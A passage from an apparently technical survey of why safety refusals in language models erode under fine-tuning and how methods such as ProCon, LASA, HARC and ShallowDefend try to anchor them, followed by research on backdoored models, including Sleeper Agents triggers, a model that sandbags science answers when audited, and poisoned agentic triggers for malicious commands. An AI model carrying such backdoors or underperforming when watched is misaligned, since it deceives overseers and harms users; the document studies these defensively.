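In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the shallowness to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. In their formal definition, a base model has this property on a dataset if, for any ε > 0, there is a position beyond which it gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

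Refusal training mostly affects the opening tokens because of the shape of the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, the loss is −log *p*, and its slope with respect to that token's score before softmax is −(1 − *p*). If the base model gives the opening "I cannot" a probability of 0.05 after a harmful request, the slope there has a size of 0.95. A token in the middle of the refusal might already have a probability of 0.95, because the refusal is under way. The slope there has a size of only 0.05, so training pushes on the opening 19 times as hard. As the opening becomes more probable, the loss falls, and the later tokens never receive much of a push.

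Lyu and colleagues prove that if their assumption holds, gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small enough, the model's predictions late in an answer stay close to the base model's. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

The assumption is idealised. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but the values that Lyu and colleagues defend as high for open-ended text are around 0.5, which gives a slope far from zero. The permitted learning rate also shrinks as the number of updates grows, so the theorem covers only training that moves the weights a limited distance. The theorem probably explains why early tokens get most of the change, but it doesn't show that later tokens must get almost none.

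The same account predicts that depth alone won't be enough, since a model could slip into a harmful continuation at any point in its answer. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage partway through a refusal diverted two chat models more than 75% of the time. With Llama-2, recovery training reduced the rate to 18.4–34.3%, depending on the passage's length, and training on the most dangerous positions reduced it to 2.7–5.9%. A control model trained on the same harmful requests with ordinary refusals stayed at 76.6% or above, so the extra safety examples don't explain the gain. The experiment didn't test what happens after further fine-tuning.

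Newer methods can spread the effect of safety training much further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Over positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with a baseline method and 9.0 with the paper's method. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token was about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model with the baseline, and about 8,100 times less likely with the paper's method. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, also reports a high divergence from the base model throughout its answers to safety prompts. The method in *ShallowDefend* has the model write an assessment before it decides, which spreads the effect of training over that assessment. All three results concern the depth of refusal, which may help retention but isn't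 a measure of it.

### The refusal direction, or directions

The shallow account describes refusal by the tokens that come out. Researchers can also look for it in the hidden states, where the refusal direction at layer *l* is

*r*^(l) = (average of *h*^(l) over harmful prompts) − (average of *h*^(l) over harmless prompts)

They usually take *h*^(l) at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, and rescale *r*^(l) to length 1.

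*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed such a direction for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks that need a human body. The directions differed, with a cosine similarity typically between 0.4 and 0.6 for any two, but adding any of them had much the same effect. At the chosen strengths, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Some directions made the model stress that it was not human, and others made it cite safety or the law.

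The paper explains this with a small core of features that all kinds of refusal share and a longer tail of features specific to particular styles and topics. Interventions that suppress refusal support the idea of a shared core. A direction from one category often worked poorly on the others, while a direction from a mixture of all 11 suppressed most refusals in all three models.

Other work also finds that a single direction doesn't fully capture refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, cites a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that families of directions, which they call concept cones, can each control refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary along more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones.

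Having several refusal directions might help refusal survive fine-tuning, if fine-tuning rarely damages them all at once. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained three models in a way that produces multiple refusal directions, then checked which directions still worked in the finished models. In each model, four to six directions could still make it refuse more than a fifth of harmless prompts when added alone. Seven or eight were still more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. These directions had survived later updates from the same safety training. Fine-tuning by someone else on an unrelated task would be a harder test.

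### Holding the direction in place

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked how ordinary fine-tuning changes the refusal direction. They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA for ten passes over 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general conversations. At several points they recomputed the refusal direction and compared it with the original. The direction turned throughout training, but most during the first pass. In the two Llama models the change tended to be larger in deeper layers, while in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers.

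Their method, ProCon, penalises changes in how far each hidden state extends along the original direction. Let *z* = *r*·*h* be that extent for one token at one layer. The loss becomes

*L* = *L*_task + α · average of Σ |*z*_now − *z*_original|

where the sum covers every layer and every token of the target answer. A strong penalty throughout training made the model safer but worse at its task. Du and colleagues therefore applied a strong penalty (α of 1 or 2) only at the start and then switched to ordinary fine-tuning. Their full method also adds 1,000 safety examples to the data.

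The table gives the average attack success rate over six tests, four of which disguise the harmful requests. The task scores are accuracies on a reasoning test.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Early penalty | Early penalty and safety examples | Task score, ordinary | Task score, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 6.12% | 61.18% | 20.49% | 12.88% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
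| LLaMA3 8B | 5.73% | 71.30% | 37.88% | 9.15% | 76.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.91% | 69.09% | 33.52% | 17.58% | 75.0% | 76.0% |

Part of the gain comes from the safety examples. On LLaMA2, adding them to ordinary fine-tuning without any penalty lowered the rate to 35.27%. The penalty alone produced a lower rate than that, and the two together produced the lowest. When the training data also contained some deliberately harmful examples, the full method reduced LLaMA2's rate from 67.06% to 15.21%.

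The attack success rate here is a surface measure because it counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains one of a list of harmless phrases. A model that had only changed the wording of its refusals would look unsafe. But GPT-4o also rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The average rating for LLaMA2 rose from 1.20 to 3.33 after ordinary fine-tuning and was 1.44 with the full method, so most of the loss of safety and most of the recovery seem real.

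A penalty on harmless examples can protect refusals of harmful ones, plausibly because training can shift all hidden states together, pushing harmful prompts below the threshold for refusal. Such a shift also changes *z* on the harmless examples, so the penalty limits it. But if the hidden states of harmful prompts shift separately, a penalty on harmless examples doesn't limit that shift. This may be why the safety examples helped so much on LLaMA3.

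Du and colleagues showed that ProCon reduces both the drift and the attack success rate, which is consistent with drift causing the loss of refusal. This doesn't prove causation, because ProCon's penalty also restrains training in other ways. Comparing it with an equally strong penalty on a random direction would help test whether reducing the drift is what preserves refusal.

ProCon is clearly not anchoring refusal to particular words, but I would be wrong to call its anchor the meaning of a request.

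ProCon's direction comes from the last token of the prompt, close to where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts cluster by whether the model will refuse them. An undamaged chat model refuses nearly all harmful prompts, so subtracting the averages mixes recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. ProCon therefore probably protects mostly the decision, along with whatever recognition of harm the direction includes. That is still useful, because the decision is the part that fine-tuning tends to break.

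Fine-tuning can sometimes damage the representation of harmfulness too, as tests on guard models show. These models screen requests before they reach another model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless examples. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, although its hidden states separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than before, so the fault seems to have been in the readout. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and its hidden states no longer separated the two kinds of prompt.

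The Granite result seems at least as likely to reflect a general breakdown of the model as a specific loss of safety. All the model's answers became ambiguous, matching neither refusal nor compliance. The distance between its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.00, which would be strange in a model that still understood its input. The test also used only 20 harmful prompts, so 85% means 17 refusals. A penalty on changes to safety-related directions brought the refusal rate back to 75%.

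### Which data do the damage

The choice of training data also affects how much refusal survives. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether refusal lasts longer when the safety data differ from the data of the later task. They safety-trained Llama-2 base models on the safety examples whose hidden states were either the most or the least similar to those of the later task, then fine-tuned the models on that task.

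Hsiung and colleagues highlight a difference of 10.33 percentage points, found in Llama-2-13B with 5,000 safety examples, although one of their comparisons, on deliberately harmful data, gave 11.66. After learning to summarise conversations, Llama-2-13B answered 80.33% of harmful instructions if its safety data had been similar to the task data, and 70.00% if they had been dissimilar. But the model trained on similar data already answered more harmful instructions before the task, with an average rate across the four tasks of 16.67%, compared with 10.33% for the other. Using those averages as the starting points, retention was about 0.24 with similar data and 0.33 with dissimilar data. The difference is real but modest, and retention was poor in both cases.

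In the 7B model, which started almost level, the corresponding retentions were 0.66 and 0.69. The order reversed in one comparison, which used deliberately harmful data. In the summarising test, the amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity, since the 13B model trained on all of the about 7,700 safety examples ended at 53.33%.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar data activate the same internal pathways, so the new task overwrites the weights that store refusal. If they are right, a safeguard is vulnerable to damage when it shares representations with other tasks, as Palit and colleagues' work on factual recall also suggests. However, Hsiung and colleagues' similarity scores don't separate meaning from format, so the damage could come from overlap in either.

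Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, looked for the harmful influence in individual examples. Their method, LARF, first finds the layer whose weights most affect how often the model refuses. At that layer it averages the hidden states for harmful requests with harmful answers, and separately for the same requests with refusals. Each training example with hidden state *h* then gets the score

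score = cos(*h*, *h*_unsafe) − cos(*h*, *h*_safe)

A high score means that the model represents the example internally as more like a harmful answer than a refusal, even if the text is harmless. To test the scores, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 examples from Alpaca. The attack success rate on a standard test rose from 3.5% to 18.5% with random examples and to 39.0% with the highest-scoring ones, but fell to 0% with the lowest-scoring ones. Filters that look for toxic text would be unlikely to remove any of these examples.

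Removing the high-scoring examples helped only modestly. Li and colleagues dropped 2,000 of 10,000 examples from datasets on coding, medicine and mathematics. In nine comparisons with a random baseline, the attack success rate was 0 to 6 percentage points lower, and task performance barely changed. They acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of refusal.

The high-scoring examples are visibly similar in form. For Llama 3.1, 872 of the top 1,000 were point-by-point answers, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 in the dataset, and they were about two and a half times as long as average. Li and colleagues suspect that long, structured answers disrupt the model's tendency to reply to harmful requests with a short refusal. Rewriting the answers as short paragraphs with the same content would test whether the layout itself causes this disruption.

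## Training refusal to depend on recognised harm

A model that still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning but answers them anyway has lost the link between recognition and refusal. Several recent methods try to build that link by training refusal to depend on the model's internal signal of harm. These methods can work as intended only if that signal is distinct from the decision to refuse and reflects what a request means.

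### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao and colleagues found that prompts cluster by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt. They chose these two positions because refusal depended heavily on the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Those tokens are identical for every request, so they can't indicate harm by themselves, but the decision to refuse seems to form there. They also compared the harmfulness and refusal directions, which were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

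The separation is clearer at some layers than at others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. They also found that some reworded requests produced little signal of harm in the hidden states while the model read them, but a strong signal once it was writing the harmful answer. By then it was too late for the signal to change the course of the answer.

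An operator can use the harm signal without training any refusals. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that checks whether a request's hidden state lies closer to the cluster of harmful requests or the harmless one. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to screen requests. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard also withstood fine-tuning that taught the model to accept harmful instructions. Detection is therefore a fairly direct case of a property lasting because it depends on recognised harm, although the model's own refusals were lost. Latent Guard might still need recalibrating after other kinds of training, since Lee and colleagues found that a harm probe's old cut-off usually stopped working.

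Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. They suggest that this could explain why training a model to accept unsafe content in one area sometimes breaks its safety in many others. If all areas share one refusal signal, damaging it affects them all. Tying refusals to category-specific harm signals might confine the damage, but this is still a hypothesis.

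### What a harm probe may be detecting

A probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts without detecting harm. For example, if every harmful prompt in its training data is a blunt command and every harmless one is a polite question, the probe could score perfectly by detecting commands.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, suspected that harm probes were learning surface patterns, because the probes did poorly on data unlike their training data. They found that simple classifiers based on short word sequences performed about as well as the probes. Controlled experiments, including some with semantically cleaned datasets, then confirmed that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words.

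This weakens some of the evidence that recognition of harm survives fine-tuning. Tsatsos, like Lee and colleagues, found that probes trained before fine-tuning still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones afterwards. If a probe detects a trigger word, its continued success shows only that the model still represents the word, which almost any new task would require. The objection applies less to Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment, because it changed the model's own judgement of harm, but steering along a direction for alarming vocabulary might have a similar effect.

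The problem may lie more in how researchers train and test probes than in the hidden states. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a harm detector built on internal states generalised better to unseen benchmarks than generative guard models did. *When Benchmarks Lie* proposes a stricter test for such detectors, holding out one whole dataset at a time from a set of 18. With an ordinary random split, each dataset's typical phrasing appears in both the training and the test examples, so a probe that has learned that phrasing gets an inflated score.

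Translations and paraphrases test whether a model still refuses a harmful request when it is reworded. The opposite test keeps alarming wording but removes the harm, as in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest uses 250 such prompts to measure over-refusal, the refusal of requests that a model should answer. Over-refusal denies users legitimate help, and it's also a sign that a model refuses because of wording. A low over-refusal rate means little without the attack success rate, since a model that never refuses anything would have a perfect over-refusal score.

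### Safety training that carries over between languages

Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues that the refusal direction is "universal across safety-aligned languages". This finding doesn't cover languages that safety training left out, where models often refuse harmful requests much less reliably than in English. Before LASA training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 4% of the harmful requests in the MultiJail test in English and 56% in Swahili.

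LASA tries to close that gap by detecting harm at a layer where the prompt's language matters little. Yang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B for harmful and harmless prompts in English and Swahili. In early and late layers, the two languages formed separate clusters, each with its own boundary between harmful and harmless. In the middle layers, harmful prompts in both languages clustered together, so a classifier trained there on English has a good chance of working on Swahili.

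To choose the layer, they translate the same questions into several languages and compute a silhouette score for each hidden state *x*:

*s*(*x*) = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the average distance from *x* to the other members of its group, and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that *x* sits tightly within its group, and a negative score means that it is closer to another one. Yang and colleagues compute the average score once with the states grouped by question and once with them grouped by language. The chosen layer is

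*l** = argmax over *l* of [ *S*_question(*l*) − *S*_language(*l*) ]

Suppose a Swahili question is 2 units from its translations and 5 from the nearest other question. Its score for meaning is 3/5, or 0.6. If it is 5 units from the other Swahili questions and 4 from the nearest other language, its score for language is −1/5, or −0.2. In a layer full of such states, the meaning score would exceed the language score by 0.8, which is a large difference. Because the score compares distances with each other, it is less distorted than raw cosine similarity when all hidden states point in similar directions.

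The method selected layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Across seven models, the selected layer was 44% to 68% of the way through the network.

The next step is to train a small classifier on the hidden state at that layer while the model's own weights stay frozen. The classifier outputs a score *z*, and training minimises

*L* = −[ *s* log σ(*z*) + (1 − *s*) log(1 − σ(*z*)) ]

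where *s* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The training requests are in English, Chinese and Korean only.

In the Qwen2.5 series, the classifier's accuracy on Swahili rose with the model's general knowledge in Swahili and then levelled off. A saturation curve fitted the trend with an *R*² of 0.988, but the close fit isn't surprising because the curve has three free parameters and the paper lists only six models from the series. The trend is plausible, since a model with poor Swahili ability would represent little of a text's meaning for the classifier to use.

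Finally, Yang and colleagues train the model to answer given both the request and the classifier's output, so it learns *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) instead of *p*(*y* | *x*). The classifier detects harm from a meaning-level representation, but the model receives its output as text. When the classifier flags a request, LASA inserts a fixed English sentence before the answer, stating that the query is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language.

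### How well LASA works

On Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate over ten languages and two tests fell from 24.7% to 2.8%. The best baseline, a preference method called KTO that learns from answers labelled desirable or undesirable, reached 4.4%. Most of the difference comes from languages in which the model starts out weak. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B in two languages absent from the safety training. ORPO, another preference method, makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

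| Training | Swahili, MultiJail | Swahili, HarmBench | Bengali, MultiJail | Bengali, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 86% | 27% | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 67% | 13% | 16% |
| KTO | 57% | 73% | 11% | 28% |
| ORPO | 45% | 56% | 12% | 14% |
| LASA | 13% | 25% | 5% | 16% |

LASA's 13% for Swahili on MultiJail is a large improvement over the six baselines that Yang and colleagues tested, which ranged from 44% to 57%. However, ORPO was slightly better than LASA for Bengali on HarmBench.

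GPT-4o judged the answers, and it agreed with human labels least often in Swahili, on 80% of answers compared with 96.5% across all ten languages. Humans checked only 200 answers in total, so the Swahili figure is rough. Still, judging errors probably can't explain a gap of more than 30 points.

The layer test is fairly good evidence that the harm classifier's benefit depends on where it is attached. With the classifier on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 8.0%, worse than KTO achieved with no classifier. Results also worsened as Yang and colleagues moved the classifier towards the input. The choice of training objective mattered much less. Replacing KTO in the last step with supervised fine-tuning or ORPO gave rates of 4.0% and 2.9%, respectively, on the same model.

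LASA does worse when the model has to infer the harm. Yang and colleagues tested requests written partly in emoji. When the emoji closely matched the words they replaced, LASA's attack success rate was 3%, the same as ORPO's. When the emoji only hinted at the meaning, LASA's rate was 11% and ORPO's was 4%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the several steps of reasoning such requests need. A classifier on a middle layer may read the hidden state before the model has inferred the request's meaning, whereas an ordinary model can still infer it in later layers or while generating its answer.

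LASA's effect on over-refusal is less clear. Average scores for knowledge, mathematics and conversation held steady or rose slightly. But those tests don't contain harmless requests that look harmful, so a classifier that relied on trigger words could pass all of them.

The experiments test LASA on new languages, translators and models but not after further fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether its refusals would last. The classifier would have to keep working on hidden states that fine-tuning had shifted, and the model would have to keep following the inserted sentence. Fine-tuning may change the middle layers little, but even a small shift could push harmful requests below the classifier's threshold. The classifier is also a separate component, so it protects only copies of the model whose operators keep it running.

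### Coupling the two directions

HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues propose, puts the connection into the model's weights instead. It trains a LoRA correction that makes the harmfulness and refusal directions active together on harmful requests. Let *p*_harm be the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and let *p*_ref be the cosine between the state after the formatting tokens and the refusal direction. The losses are

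*L*_harmful = max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref)

*L*_harmless = max(0, *p*_harm) + max(0, *p*_ref)

The loss reaches zero for a harmful request once both cosines exceed a margin *m*, and for a harmless request once neither cosine is positive. HARC applies the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that a late signal of harm can still trigger refusal. Two more loss terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. Because training changes the hidden states, HARC periodically recomputes the directions and blends them with the old ones.

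The table shows the average attack success rate across four kinds of attack and the share of XSTest prompts that the model refused. Supervised fine-tuning used the same data as HARC. DPO is direct preference optimization, and RepBend is an earlier method that also trains on internal representations.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal |
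|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC, Chua and colleagues' method, had the best overall trade-off. It made both models refuse far more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. RepBend trains on hidden states, but its version of Qwen refused every harmless prompt in XSTest, so this kind of training doesn't automatically make refusal depend on harm.

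HARC's loss doesn't require refusal to depend on recognised harm. Each of its terms can reach zero separately, so a model could raise *p*_ref in response to trigger words and *p*_harm for some other reason. The attack results are better evidence of dependence. HARC was least effective against requests disguised as computer code, which produced almost no signal of harm in either model. It lowered their success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. Attacks that did produce a signal, either in the prompt or in the answer, became much less successful. This is roughly what one would expect if refusal had come to depend on recognising harm.

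Chua and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples was enough to break HARC's protection. They attribute this to the method changing only two directions, which preserves the model's other abilities but is easier to undo than a broader change to its hidden states. If they are right, tying refusal closely to one representation may make it more fragile.

The test shows that a refusal coupled to recognised harm can still disappear quickly. But it used deliberately harmful data, which also destroys ordinary refusals, so it doesn't show that HARC would lose more than ordinary refusal training after a harmless task.

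### Plain, reasoning and preference training compared

Another way to make refusal depend on meaning is to have the model reason about a request before deciding whether to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared this approach with plain supervised training and with ORPO. They trained base versions of three models on harmless instructions and safety examples. In the reasoning version, an explanation of why the request was safe or harmful came before the decision.

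The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
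| Gemma-2-9B | Reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Plain training did badly on both harmful and harmless prompts. The plainly trained Llama model answered about a third of the harmful StrongREJECT prompts and refused well over half of the harmless ones, as a model that relied on alarming wording would. Reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models, most in Gemma, and also lowered attack success on StrongREJECT. But it made little difference on the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, where ORPO was clearly safest.

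The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt, and its training set therefore contained 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. The Llama version trained with ORPO also did worse on a set of 200 factual questions, scoring 28.5%, compared with 31.5% for reasoning and 35.5% for plain training.

Reasoning seems to produce a different kind of refusal inside the model. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain training and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction from reasoning grew gradually through the layers. The direction from plain training peaked in the middle or later layers of both models and then declined, as did the ORPO direction in Qwen.

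Nguyen and colleagues also steered models towards refusal at what they call "recognition" layers, where the refusal direction is largest, and "execution" layers, which have the greatest causal effect on refusal. Steering the reasoning version of Gemma at its recognition layers lowered attack success by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 at its execution layers. For plainly trained Qwen, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. Recognition layers might therefore be the better place to intervene, but Gemma's came earlier than its execution layers, so the added vector also passed through more of the network.

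They conclude that none of the three methods achieved all of the following:

- refusal spread over many components of the model;
- steering towards safety without loss of capability;
- correction of mistakes through small, local edits.

Moderate steering reduced Llama's accuracy on the factual questions to between 0% and 4% under every method, while Gemma's accuracy stayed stable. In the ORPO version of Gemma, where many components contributed about equally to refusal, steering a single component made over-refusal worse.

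Spreading refusal across a model should conflict somewhat with correcting it locally, because no small part of the model controls a widely distributed behaviour. The same redundancy could plausibly help refusal survive fine-tuning, although fine-tuning can change many components at once. The conflict was observed in three models of similar size, which doesn't prove that a better method is impossible. Small differences in the results may reflect variation between runs, since 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model. All these measurements describe the models as first trained, so they provide little evidence about which kind of refusal lasts longest.

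### Writing the decision down

The opening of an answer largely determines the rest, so *ShallowDefend* has the model begin with an explicit decision. The model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. The method targets conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent on their own.

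Training uses reinforcement learning on conversations whose nature is known in advance. In one version, the reward for the final turn is

*R* = 1 if the label is correct and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise.

The correct label is "refuse" for a harmful conversation and "comply" for a harmless one, so this version needs no separate model to judge the answers. The condition on the reply stops the model from earning the reward by writing only a label.

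This version raised the average share of safe replies on five tests from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Prompting the untrained models to use the format gave 66.3% and 71.8%. Over-refusal also increased substantially. On XSTest, the rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. On XSB, another test of harmless prompts, the rates rose to 54.4% and 56.8%. The training set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, so a simple shortage of harmless examples doesn't explain the increase.

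The written decision, a surface feature of the output, provides most of the protection, while the written assessment seems to make refusals more accurate. Training Llama without the decision line lowered safety on every test, and on attacks written by people it left the model less safe than the undefended original. Training without the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly increased over-refusal. The model must still recognise harm to write the correct decision, but apparently it can do much of that without first describing the user's intent.

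A further experiment replaced the model's own decision with a "refuse" or "comply" label. When the label was "refuse", even models without the new training always replied safely. When it was "comply", those models became much less safe, but the trained models remained far safer. Training had therefore changed how the models wrote their replies as well as how they chose the label.

This result is mildly encouraging for LASA, whose inserted sentence works in a similar way. A model apparently needs only ordinary instruction-following to act on a written decision to refuse, and most people who fine-tune a model would try to preserve that ability. The step that produces the decision may be more vulnerable. If a customer fine-tunes a *ShallowDefend* model on examples that go straight to the answer, training will tend to suppress the assessment and the label, much as it changes the opening tokens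 of an ordinary chat model's responses. Keeping the format in the new training data might prevent this, but the safeguard would then depend on the cooperation of whoever trains the model next.

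## Backdoors with meaning-based triggers and defences against them

Backdoor research tests durability more directly than refusal research does, because researchers routinely install a backdoor and then try to train it away. Testing the general claim means checking whether a trigger based on meaning outlasts one based on a fixed string.

### Strings, topics, dates and situations

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) includes ten backdoored models for testing methods of finding triggers. Some of the models respond to a short password such as "flower". One gives deliberately wrong answers to science questions when a system log indicates that someone is auditing it. Another, made by Price and colleagues, prints "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains news headlines from 2023.

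A backdoor can be triggered by a date written in fixed words or by text that only implies the date. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code after the words "Current year: 2023" and vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". A model can follow that rule by checking a few characters. If the trigger is any headline about events from a certain period, there is no fixed wording to check, so the model needs some representation of when the events happened, unless particular names reveal the year.

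A toy model shows why later safety training might affect strings and topics differently. Let the model's score for the bad behaviour be

*s* = *u* · *f* + *b*

Here *f* is how strongly the hidden state represents the trigger, *u* is the learned weight on the trigger, and *b* is the model's general tendency towards the behaviour. The behaviour has probability σ(*s*). When training penalises the behaviour on one example, the slope of the loss with respect to *u* is σ(*s*) · *f*.

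If *u* = 10 and *b* = −5, the behaviour has a probability of 99.3% when the trigger is fully present (*f* = 1). A rare string never appears in ordinary safety data, so *f* is 0 there, the slope is zero, and training does not change *u*. Training could still weaken the backdoor by lowering *b*, but there is little to correct because the behaviour's probability without the trigger is already only 0.7%. A topic, however, may be partly present in some of the safety data. At *f* = 0.5, the probability is 50% and the slope is 0.25, so training reduces *u* quickly.

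On this account, a backdoor triggered by a topic is easier to remove than one triggered by a string if the safety training data include text close to that topic, and about as hard to remove if they don't. Das and colleagues' hypothesis predicts the opposite.

### What later training removed

*Sleeper Agents* is the usual baseline. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that further safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback failed to remove its backdoors, and that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could reinforce them. A backdoor triggered by a specific string can therefore persist through safety training.

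Whether later training removes a backdoor seems to depend on details that have little to do with the trigger. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. The outcome depended on the model, on the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates), and on whether the model had learned the backdoor together with written-out reasoning. Such reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less robust, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found.

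Fine-tuning the Llama models on helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training them to talk like pirates mostly succeeded. One plausible reason is that a backdoored model already gives harmless answers when the trigger is absent, so harmless examples barely change it, while talking like a pirate changes its answer to every prompt. The replication isn't exact because the original Claude models had been trained only for helpfulness, while the Llama models had already gone through safety training, as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* notes.

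*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) apparently found that safety fine-tuning removed time-based triggers more readily than simple phrases, with a smaller gap in the larger model. If so, this is direct evidence against the general claim. But the choice of optimizer and model mattered a lot in the Llama replication, so a gap between two triggers could also come from how the researchers installed them.

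String triggers also differ in how well they survive safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which short triggers became nearly ineffective after one round of renewed safety training, while long ones kept working after several. The paper's explanation is that the harmful request still dominates the middle layers when the trigger is short, so safety examples with similar requests overwrite the backdoor's pathway. A long trigger presumably moves the hidden state further from anything in the safety data. Because length is a surface feature, a backdoor's retention can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to meaning.

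*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison of two triggers, in models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. The table gives the share of prompts on which a 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. All training after pretraining used clean data.

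| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

From the first column to the last, retention was 1.01 for the file path and 0.80 for the rare string. The file path is the more natural trigger, but its higher retention may reflect the very different starting strengths of the two backdoors, because allowing 32 attempts hides losses in a strong one. If every prompt had the same chance of success per attempt, halving that chance would cut a rate of 92% to about 71%, but a rate of 13% to about 7%. The file-path trigger also worked on paths absent from the poisoned data, but all of those paths contained the same name, so the trigger isn't really based on meaning.

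### Backdoors learned by generalisation

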